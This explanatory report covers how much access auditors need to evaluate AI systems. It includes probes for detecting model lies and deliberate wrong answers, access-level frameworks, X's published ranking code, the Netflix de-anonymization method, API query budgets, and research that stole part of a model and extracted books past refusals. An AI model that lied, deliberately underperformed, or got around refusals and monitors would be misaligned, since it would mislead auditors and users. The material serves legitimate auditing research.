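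The table shows the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The first hidden layer made the largest difference. An auditor with that layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 of an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. On average, more data made up for most but not all of the missing access. The other hidden layers added little. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, averaged across the four models. The probe's size mattered more when data was scarce. With 100 conversations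 and one hidden layer, it changed the score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model.

Results differed considerably across the four models. With 3,000 conversations, a small probe given only the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A regulator who tested only Gemma might therefore require too little access for audits of Mistral. Mistral was also an exception to the pattern above, since 3,000 conversations without hidden layers gave a better result than 100 conversations with one hidden layer.

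Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that had not been in their training, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a hazardous question, or claiming a character opposite to the one it usually described. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. The probes did worst when a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. With 3,000 training conversations, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra resources sometimes lowered scores. For probes that could see hidden layers, increasing the training conversations from 100 to 3,000 reduced the average score on new lies by about 0.02.

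A likely reason is that a model computes its hidden layers after reading the system prompt, so a probe that reads those layers may have partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie. Many of the lies an auditor cares about would not follow such an instruction. The high scores on familiar lies are therefore weak evidence that an auditor could catch a deployed model deceiving its users without being instructed to.

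Even a good lie detector can raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies are lies, the detector would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies. More than 98% of its alarms would be false, so the auditor would need another way to check them.

### How far the results reach

The fairness and faked-answer results come from tiny classifiers with five numerical inputs, trained on invented data. The language models were much larger, but the researchers studied them on only one type of task, using ready-made conversations. The researchers also knew which answers were fake and which replies were lies, and used those labels to train the probes. An auditor who suspects an unfamiliar model of lying may have no labelled examples.

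The probes may understate what a skilled auditor could do with the same access, because another method might work better. But other features of the experiment inflate the probes' results. For instance, the fairness figures come from the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test itself, so a typical probe would have done worse.

"Compute" here also refers only to the size of the probe. It leaves out most of the computing an audit might use, such as running the audited model or searching for jailbreaks. In the lie-detection task, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes, which suggests that larger probes would add little. This does not show that auditing a language model takes little computing overall.

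The auditor in the experiment could see the model's hidden layers but could not fine-tune the model, calculate gradients to search for jailbreaks, inspect the training data or read internal documents. The experiment therefore did not test most of the techniques that Casper and colleagues consider the main benefits of deeper access. It supports them on one important point, because it included a form of cheating that black-box access could not detect at all. It also shows that an auditor can answer some questions well without access to the model's internals.

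### Access levels and assurance levels

Owners and auditors need a way to describe the access they have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, based on published evaluations, existing research and discussions with experts. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time for testing, and includes everything in the levels below it.

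| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, topics excluded from training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: word probabilities, responses of the safety filters, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Detailed test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
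| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

Even AL1 gives an auditor far more access than the public has, and more than some professional evaluators have received. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, well short of the 20 business days that AL1 provides. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could already provide AL2 without significant security risks, but describe AL3 as more experimental.

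Deeper access sometimes saves time. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot answers "yes" to a question it doesn't always answer the same way. Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 attempts. If the auditor can see the probability the model assigns to "yes", a single request may be enough. But more information isn't always useful. An auditor with a week for testing may not have time to read hundreds of pages about the training data.

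Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another, whereas Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because more queries can replace access to internals when the auditor is measuring something visible in the outputs, such as a fairness gap, but are a poor replacement when the auditor is looking for something that may never appear in the outputs during a test. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find with black-box access even if the auditor has the full training dataset.

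The levels describe what an auditor receives, not how much the audit improves. No experiment has compared AL1, AL2 and AL3 audits of the same model.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), credible audits under this framework depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. But even deep access may give the public little reason for confidence if, for example, an auditor has white-box access for three days and uses it to answer only questions the owner has chosen.

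Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. An auditor could not find that out by querying the model or examining its weights. Apollo also notes that a model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, while outside evaluators have often tested only the finished version. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Casper and others, makes a similar case for giving evaluators access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents. The reasoning is persuasive, but nobody has yet measured the benefit of such access the way Goyal and colleagues did for hidden layers.

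### Access and evidence

After leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discussed how to make sure the results would be useful. The title draws a good distinction, because access only lets an auditor look for evidence. Whether the auditor finds any, and what it supports, depends on the test.

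Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety tests the way scientists read one another's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of her examples, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, based on finding less of it in treated cells. That finding is consistent with the claim, but the cells could also be breaking the protein down faster.

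The researchers tested the lie detectors by measuring how well a probe separates honest replies from lies that a model told mostly because it was instructed to deceive. The results support the claim that hidden layers contain useful signals about such lies, but they don't show that an auditor with access to those layers can tell whether a model is honest. A company could truthfully announce that its auditor had white-box access and used a detector with an AUROC of 0.98, and still leave readers far too confident in the model.

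Information from the owner can have the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not have learned this from the model, but it would have needed the internal results to check the assurance.

An owner could use the distinction between access and evidence as an excuse to share less. In the faked-answer test, an auditor without access to internals did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. A good audit there required that access, though access did not guarantee one. An auditor who reports finding no problems should therefore explain which problems the available access could have revealed.

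Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that deep access may achieve little if auditors have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes building evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which auditors would try to verify or disprove. This would help both sides decide what access is necessary. For example, if a developer claims that it monitors every internal use of a model, the auditors need a complete list of those uses and the monitoring records, but may not need the weights. But a developer could avoid scrutiny of a danger by making no claim about it, so auditors would also need some freedom to choose their own questions.

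## What happens when the owner publishes the model, data or code?

Open release gives auditors the most freedom to choose their own questions. Anyone can download what the owner has published and run any test on it, without permission or supervision. Auditors can publish their findings without showing them to the owner first, and others can repeat the tests on an identical copy.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study about training chatbots to answer in the user's own variety of a language, used models released in this way. The researchers downloaded them in September and October 2026 and listed a hash for each, which identifies the exact version. None of the models was "gated", so the researchers didn't need approval to download them, and neither does anyone who wants to check the results. Weights that an owner shares only with approved researchers are closer to trust-based access.

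### Weights, code and training data

Owners often call a release open when it includes only part of the system, usually the weights. What an auditor can learn depends on which parts the owner has published.

| What the owner publishes | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Whether refusals survive fine-tuning, what the activations reveal | Which training material caused a fault |
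| Weights saved at earlier stages of training | At which stage a behaviour appeared | Which examples in that stage caused it |
| Training code and settings | What the training rewarded, how the code filtered the data | Whether the owner actually ran this code |
| Training data | Whether it contains a certain book, private details or the questions of a published test | How much of it the model learned |
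| Code of the live service | Which rules and signals the service can use | Settings and models kept outside the code |

Auditors need a combination of the model, data and code to answer some questions. For example, to find out whether a model has memorized a copyrighted book, they would look for the book in the training data and then try to make the model reproduce it.

One of the most complete recent releases is Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the release includes weights from every major stage of training, the training code and settings, the data mixtures and the testing procedures. An auditor who found that the finished model flattered its users could test the earlier versions to see when the flattery began, then check what the developers had added at that stage. Few owners of leading commercial models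 publish anything comparable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 model releases between January 2025 and October 2026 and marks Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.3 as having no open weights. Fully open models tend to be somewhat weaker than the best models whose owners publish only the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its 32-billion-parameter base model as the best fully open one of its size, but places it a few points behind the top open-weight models on some tests.

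### How a published model differs from the live product

Even a release as complete as Instella-MoE's covers only the model. If a company builds a chatbot on published weights, the download doesn't include the chatbot's system prompt, filters or user logs. An auditor may therefore get a dangerous answer from the downloaded model that a filter would have blocked in the product. The auditor may also miss a fault that comes from a badly written system prompt rather than from the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) studied how such configurations affect whether chatbots validate pseudo-science, testing several models both through an API and on the web.

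The product may also change while the published copy stays the same. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes this as drift between the production model and the audited one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi replaced one of its services but kept the same identifier, so a user who relied on the identifier would not have noticed the change. It also reports that Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 chatbot in July 2026 and released the weights later, so at first outsiders could test only the product.

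An auditor can look for drift between the downloaded model and the product by sending both the same questions. Different answers suggest that something has changed, but the auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether it was the weights, the prompt or a filter. Similar answers don't prove that the model and the product are the same.

Running a copy can also be expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes. Getting the model working outside the owner's systems also takes engineering time, according to the UK case study.

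### What X's code revealed

The social network X has several times published the code that chooses posts for its users. When the company, then called Twitter, first did so in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said the release would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

Outsiders learned from a file published with the code that the ranking gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that negative feedback also had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. But an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the data, key parameters and model weights were missing.

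In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied a later version from September 2025, which had about 615,000 lines of code. They began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code, model or data that produced it. They found 13 dead ends, where code that the feed depended on needed something X had not published.

| Question | What the code shows | What it leaves open |
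|---|---|---|
| Do paying users get more reach? | The ranking model receives the author's paid "verified" status | Whether this raises a post's score, and by how much |
| Which reactions does the feed reward? | 30 weights for predicted reactions such as likes and replies | The values in use, because the published defaults are all zero |
| How does X filter spam? | An optional filter removes posts that the language model Grok labels as spam | How Grok decides, and whether the filter is on |
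| Does X label posts by their politics? | Grok can label them left, right or neutral, and no published ranking code uses the label | What X does with the counts it can log for each viewer |
| How old can a ranked post be? | At most 48 hours | Nothing |

The auditors could therefore answer a question fully when the code contained both the rule and its values, but most of the important decisions depended on models or settings outside it. The release still helped them ask more precise questions. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone and the author's paid status was an input to the ranking model, so an investigator could ask X to score matching posts with that status switched on and off.

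Published code can mislead auditors too. X's 2025 release still contained parts of its 2023 system that the new feed no longer used. One old rule let paying users' posts reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from the strangers' networks. Bekavac and Mayer found that this rule no longer ran, but an auditor who had not checked might have reported it as current.

The published code also fell behind the live system. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied had received only two substantial updates since its first release. In January 2026, X published a new version in a separate repository, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). That version came out on 20 January, so X should have published four updates by mid-May. The repository showed only three commits (saved sets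 of changes) when its description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), announced the update of 15 May. In July, between that update and the next major one, X changed its live ranking to favour posts from people who follow each other, according to Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (2026).

Newer versions of the code do not always make the system easier to understand. In a comment published by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, Gregor Wiedemann judged the January code less transparent than it first appeared. Earlier versions directly showed a preference for Musk's own posts, but in the January version a trained model selected the posts, and the code alone does not show what that model has learned.

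The August 2026 release went much further. It included working ranking weights, under which copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). X also added a page where users can see how the ranking system has affected their account and posts, though they must have published at least ten posts in the past month, according to *Auf GitHub* (Pensler). X still did not publish the live ranking model's trained weights or the prompts for labelling posts.

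Even a complete release would not prove that X runs the code it publishes. Musk appeared to accept this in July 2026. He promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would require access to X's own machines, which an open release does not provide.

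### Who else gets the release

An owner can close an auditor's API account, but it can't take back a model it has published, because other people may already have copies. If an auditor then finds a dangerous fault, the owner can release a corrected version, but anyone who has a copy of the old one can keep using it.

Publication gives competitors and criminals the same material as auditors. For example, the fine-tuning an auditor uses to test whether a model's refusals are robust can also be used by others to remove them. Bekavac and Mayer report that commentary on X's 2025 code was mostly informal posts by people who wanted to reverse-engineer the algorithm or increase the reach of their own content.

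When the release contains data about people, the owner also has to consider what strangers may already know about them.

### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for an improvement to its recommendations. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers at the end of 2005. Each subscriber's record listed the films they had rated, their scores from one to five and the dates, but not their name. Netflix said that "all customer identifying information has been removed", and that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the release was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of the data.

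Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker who knew very little about a subscriber could usually find that person's record. Their method had five steps:

1. The attacker collects a few facts about the target, such as some films they have watched and roughly when they rated them. A chat at work might be enough.
2. A program compares these facts with every record in the dataset and gives a record points for each film with a similar rating and date.
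3. The program gives rare films more weight by dividing each film's points by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
4. The program compares the two highest-scoring records. If the gap between them is no more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, it reports no match.
5. Otherwise, the attacker takes the highest-scoring record and reads the target's other ratings.

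The researchers tested how often different amounts of knowledge would single out one subscriber.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates accurate to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most-rated, of which 2 may be wrong, without dates | 84% |

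Being one of many people in a dataset gives surprisingly little protection against being identified. If each fact about a person ruled out half of the remaining records, 19 facts would be enough to pick one subscriber out of 480,189, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288. With twice as many subscribers, an attacker would need only one more fact. Knowing that someone rated an obscure film rules out far more than half, and 90% of the subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

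Publishing only a sample did not solve the problem. If the target was missing from the sample, the program could have picked out a stranger. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again. With enough starting information, the program usually reported correctly that there was no match.

Netflix's alterations to the data also did little to hide people. The researchers found two of their acquaintances in the dataset and compared each one's released ratings with those on Netflix's website. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one acquaintance, and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have hidden people better but made the data less useful for the contest. An auditor would face the same problem, since changes large enough to hide a person may also hide the pattern the auditor is looking for.

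Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the method on a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films in public, often under their real names. They found very strong matches for two of them. The best-matching Netflix record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly all the rest the gap was no more than 2. On Netflix, one of the two had rated political documentaries, films about Jesus and two works with gay themes. These ratings let the researchers guess at his politics and religion, which his public IMDb ratings did not reveal.

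The IMDb test was only a proof of concept. Its sample was tiny because the website restricted automated collection, and nobody confirmed that the two records belonged to those users, so it doesn't show how many subscribers an attacker could have identified through IMDb. The larger experiment is stronger evidence of the danger because the researchers knew which record was correct.

### The case for publishing anyway

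Supporters of openness can point out that published material attracts people the owner would not have thought to invite. Netflix released data to get better recommendations, and the release also exposed a flaw in its idea of anonymity. Researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training sets, which they could search because the data was open. Owners also have their own reasons to publish. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model, and X says it wants people to audit its code.

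If an owner has already published its weights, letting an auditor test them exposes nothing more. An owner that would otherwise keep its weights private has a much harder choice, because publishing them for one auditor gives them to everyone.

Publishing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. That is partly because companies publish so little code, but even published code can go unaudited for a long time. Bekavac and Mayer's analysis of X's September 2025 release appeared in November 2026, after X had moved to a different repository.

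### Publishing the chatbot's logs

The invented chatbot company could answer the auditor's question by publishing all 10 million conversations, with the user's age beside each one. Anyone could then label the harmful replies and check whether the rates were 0.2% for under-18s and 0.1% for adults. If two auditors disagreed about what counted as harmful, they could compare their labels conversation by conversation.

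The release would also expose every user. Removing names would probably protect them less than it protected Netflix's subscribers, because people tell a chatbot far more about themselves than their film ratings reveal. If the log linked each user's conversations, a relative who recognized one could read the rest. Removing the links would help, but some conversations would still identify the user. The log would include the 2,000 conversations in which someone under 18 had received a harmful reply.

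The company could instead publish a sample just large enough to detect the gap. That would expose far fewer people, but those in the sample would be little better protected. Publishing the weights would not expose the users, but it would not answer the question either. The company could also publish only the program it used to label harmful replies. Outsiders could then test whether the program misread teenagers' slang, but they would have to trust the two percentages.

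## What can an auditor learn through an API?

An owner unwilling to publish its model can keep it on its own machines and let auditors query it through an API. The auditor receives replies but not the weights, and the owner can record every query and close the account at any time. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, treat this as a form of structured access, in which the owner gives each researcher only the access their work requires.

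### From the public chatbot to a research API

An auditor with an ordinary account on a chatbot's website sees what other users see, including the effects of the system prompt and filters. An auditor who needs thousands of replies usually uses the API that the owner sells to software developers, so that a program can send the messages and save the replies. But the API, like a downloaded model, may lack the website's system prompt and some of its filters.

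Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve AI researchers to find out what access they needed. Sending prompts and reading replies was enough for many tests of what a model can do. Researchers who wanted to explain why a model behaved as it did needed more access, and some had dropped projects because they couldn't get it. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build research APIs with extra functions for trusted researchers.

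| Extra function | What an auditor could do with it | Main concern for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, and control over how the model picks words | Measure how close a refusal came to being an answer | Clues to the model's design |
| Fine-tuning | Test whether refusals survive further training | Removal of safeguards |
| Old versions that stay available | Repeat a test, or compare old and new models | Cost of running them |
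| Families of models that differ only in size or fine-tuning | Find out which difference causes a behaviour | Showing competitors what to aim for |
| Facts about size, training and data | Interpret the results | Trade secrets, legal claims |

Bucknall and Trager left access to a model's internals off this list because it was too sensitive and the methods for using it were immature. One interviewee thought research on internals could not yet be done through an API. NDIF, a shared computing service for researchers, has since shown that some of it can be. A researcher writes an experiment that reads or changes a model's internal values, and NDIF runs it.

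NDIF works with models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could work out its approximate weights, so a company that offered the same service for a private model would have to limit which values left its machines. It might start by releasing activations from a single hidden layer, which provided most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

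The company can limit the risk by offering different functions to different people. NTIA, a US government agency, reports in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* that GovAI proposed access tiers based on trust. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could assess each project. The board would have to decide who counts as a researcher, which is hard to do fairly.

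### Why new questions are expensive

An API works well when many auditors have similar questions. Suppose a company spends $50,000 building and checking a function that measures how often its chatbot refuses medical questions, and each audit then costs $100 to run. The average cost per audit is $200 if 500 auditors each use the function once, but $50,100 if only one does.

Many audits resemble the second case. One auditor may want to know whether the training data includes a certain newspaper's articles, and another whether people with eating disorders use the chatbot more as their illness gets worse. Neither auditor can use the function for medical refusals. The owner would have to write new software for each of them, connect it to different data and check what it might leak. OpenMined points out that a company facing many different questions would constantly be hiring engineers to extend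 its API.

The owner can therefore block a line of inquiry without refusing anyone, by not building the function it requires. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None shared information about how people used their models. The leading developers withheld training data too, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Most also failed to keep versions stable or explain clearly what had changed, which made it hard for researchers to repeat one another's work.

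### How many queries it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even when the API has the right function, an auditor may need more queries than the owner allows. The earlier result for 1,000 conversations without a harmful reply, which left rates up to about 0.3% plausible, is one case of a general rule. If *n* independent requests produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

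(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The table applies this rule, assuming that the owner allows 60 requests a minute and charges one cent for each.

| Requests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes | $30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours | $300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 days | $3,000 |
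| 3 million | 1 in a million | 35 days | $30,000 |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day. To rule out a higher rate, the auditor needs all 3 million requests to pass without a single failure. After one failure, the bound rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the auditor could only rule out rates above about 1.6 in a million.

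The auditor would also need a program to judge 3 million replies. If the program missed half of all failures, the auditor would need 6 million requests for the same assurance.

Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Higher limits cost more, which shuts out researchers with little money. In 2024, four of the six developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's survey offered researchers subsidised access, though applicants to Anthropic and OpenAI could wait four to six weeks for a decision. OpenAI also donated $1.25 million in credits to a US government programme, for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. At one cent a request, that would pay for about 40 audits of 3 million requests each. Anthropic donated credits too, but not for research on model safety.

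More money would not solve every problem with these tests, because the 3/n rule applies only to the kind of request the auditor sends. An auditor who sends 3 million versions of one question learns little about how the system answers other questions.

The rule also gives little assurance about users who are trying to make the model fail, because a patient attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made 5,179 attempts before OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to continue the text of a Harry Potter book. An auditor who stopped after 1,000 attempts could have correctly reported that such attempts succeed less than 0.3% of the time.

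### Terms of use and banned accounts

To find out whether a chatbot gives harmful replies, an auditor has to ask for them, which usually breaks the owner's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed faults in their models. The companies wrote these terms to deter criminals, but Harrington and Vermeulen note that a safety researcher and a criminal can look the same to a company watching its traffic.

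Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They describe only one case in detail, to protect the researchers' anonymity. An artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Researchers whose accounts are suspended can soon lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and a company may also block their credit cards and email addresses.

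Such suspensions may be uncommon. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates were quite low overall. But a researcher who needs the same account for other work may not want to risk losing it. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers had an incentive to choose milder tests, for instance with text instead of more provocative images. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred entirely.

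Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and another law covers people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, but NTIA notes that this and other cases have not fully ended independent researchers' fears.

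### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Safe harbours at the time mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways into someone else's account.

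Criminals might pose as researchers to get these protections. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behave, not on who they claim to be, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal promise, because a court can examine conduct afterwards. It works less well for the technical promise, because an attacker whose account stays open may get what they wanted before anyone reviews the case.

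Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies would then have less chance to favour friendly researchers, but they could still exclude their critics by accepting only a few partner organisations. Companies can also relax their usual enforcement, as Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI did for an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. They supplied special APIs with high rate limits that would not ban people for inappropriate prompts. However, the participants worked on secure laptops, which made misuse easier to control than it would be for researchers working from home.

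OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered. Meta and Anthropic still reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That weakens the promise of safe harbour, because a company embarrassed by a finding also judges the researcher who made it.

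In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own systems. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue them. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour, and it did not mention account suspensions.

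OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled outside testing more tightly, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selected its own network of testers, some of whom might work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy expected security researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability existed. Applied to a model's behaviour, that rule would prevent most attempts to measure how often something goes wrong, though it is sensible for a flaw in a login page, where one demonstration is enough.

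### What replies reveal about the model

Owners have good reasons to monitor how people use an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some weights from private OpenAI models just by querying them.

The attack works because of the shape of a language model's last layer. This layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The scores can therefore vary only in ways that the shorter list allows. By comparing the scores from many queries, the researchers could work out the length of the shorter list, known as the model's width, and then recover the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation that they could not determine from the outputs.

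Recovering that layer from two older models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20. The researchers also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not extract the full layer from either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. A thief could not have run the model with what the researchers recovered. Still, the attack was the first to extract precise information about a deployed language model of this kind, and companies had been keeping even the width secret.

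OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss defences such as adding noise to the scores and removing a setting that lets users make chosen words more or less likely. Both would also affect honest users, including auditors. Hiding word probabilities from everyone makes some audits much slower, so an owner could instead keep them available to auditors it has vetted.

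The study depended on the owner's cooperation. The researchers tested only OpenAI's production models because no other company had given them permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed the researchers' figures, which they could not have verified through the API, and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What replies reveal about the training data

An auditor can't see a model's training data directly through an API, but the model sometimes repeats parts of it. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four commercial models would reproduce whole books from a short opening passage. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each one produced almost word for word.

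| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers counted only matching passages of at least 100 words, which a model would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The figures are not a ranking of the models, because the settings differed and each figure comes from the most successful run. This book was also an unusually easy target. Most of the experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorized by another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones that are out of copyright.

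An auditor can use a result like this to show that a text was in the training data without seeing that data. Failing to extract a book is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have trained on the book without memorizing it, or a filter may have blocked the reply. An auditor with the weights can search more thoroughly. Earlier researchers reproduced almost all of the same Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, by using a method of choosing words that commercial APIs don't offer.

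The same result can be expensive for the owner. In two US copyright cases against AI companies, the judges noted that the authors suing had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court ruled that both the memorized text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Extraction could also harm other people if the training data included their private letters or medical notes.

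Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The delay gave the companies time to fix the problem but did not require them to, and the method still worked on some of the systems when the period ended.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can also use an API for distillation, or training its own model on another model's replies. Goyal and colleagues list this among the risks of even basic API access. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager described how developers could cheaply improve a weaker model by fine-tuning it on text from a stronger one. Distillation may give the competitor some of the abilities that the owner paid to develop, though it doesn't copy the original weights.

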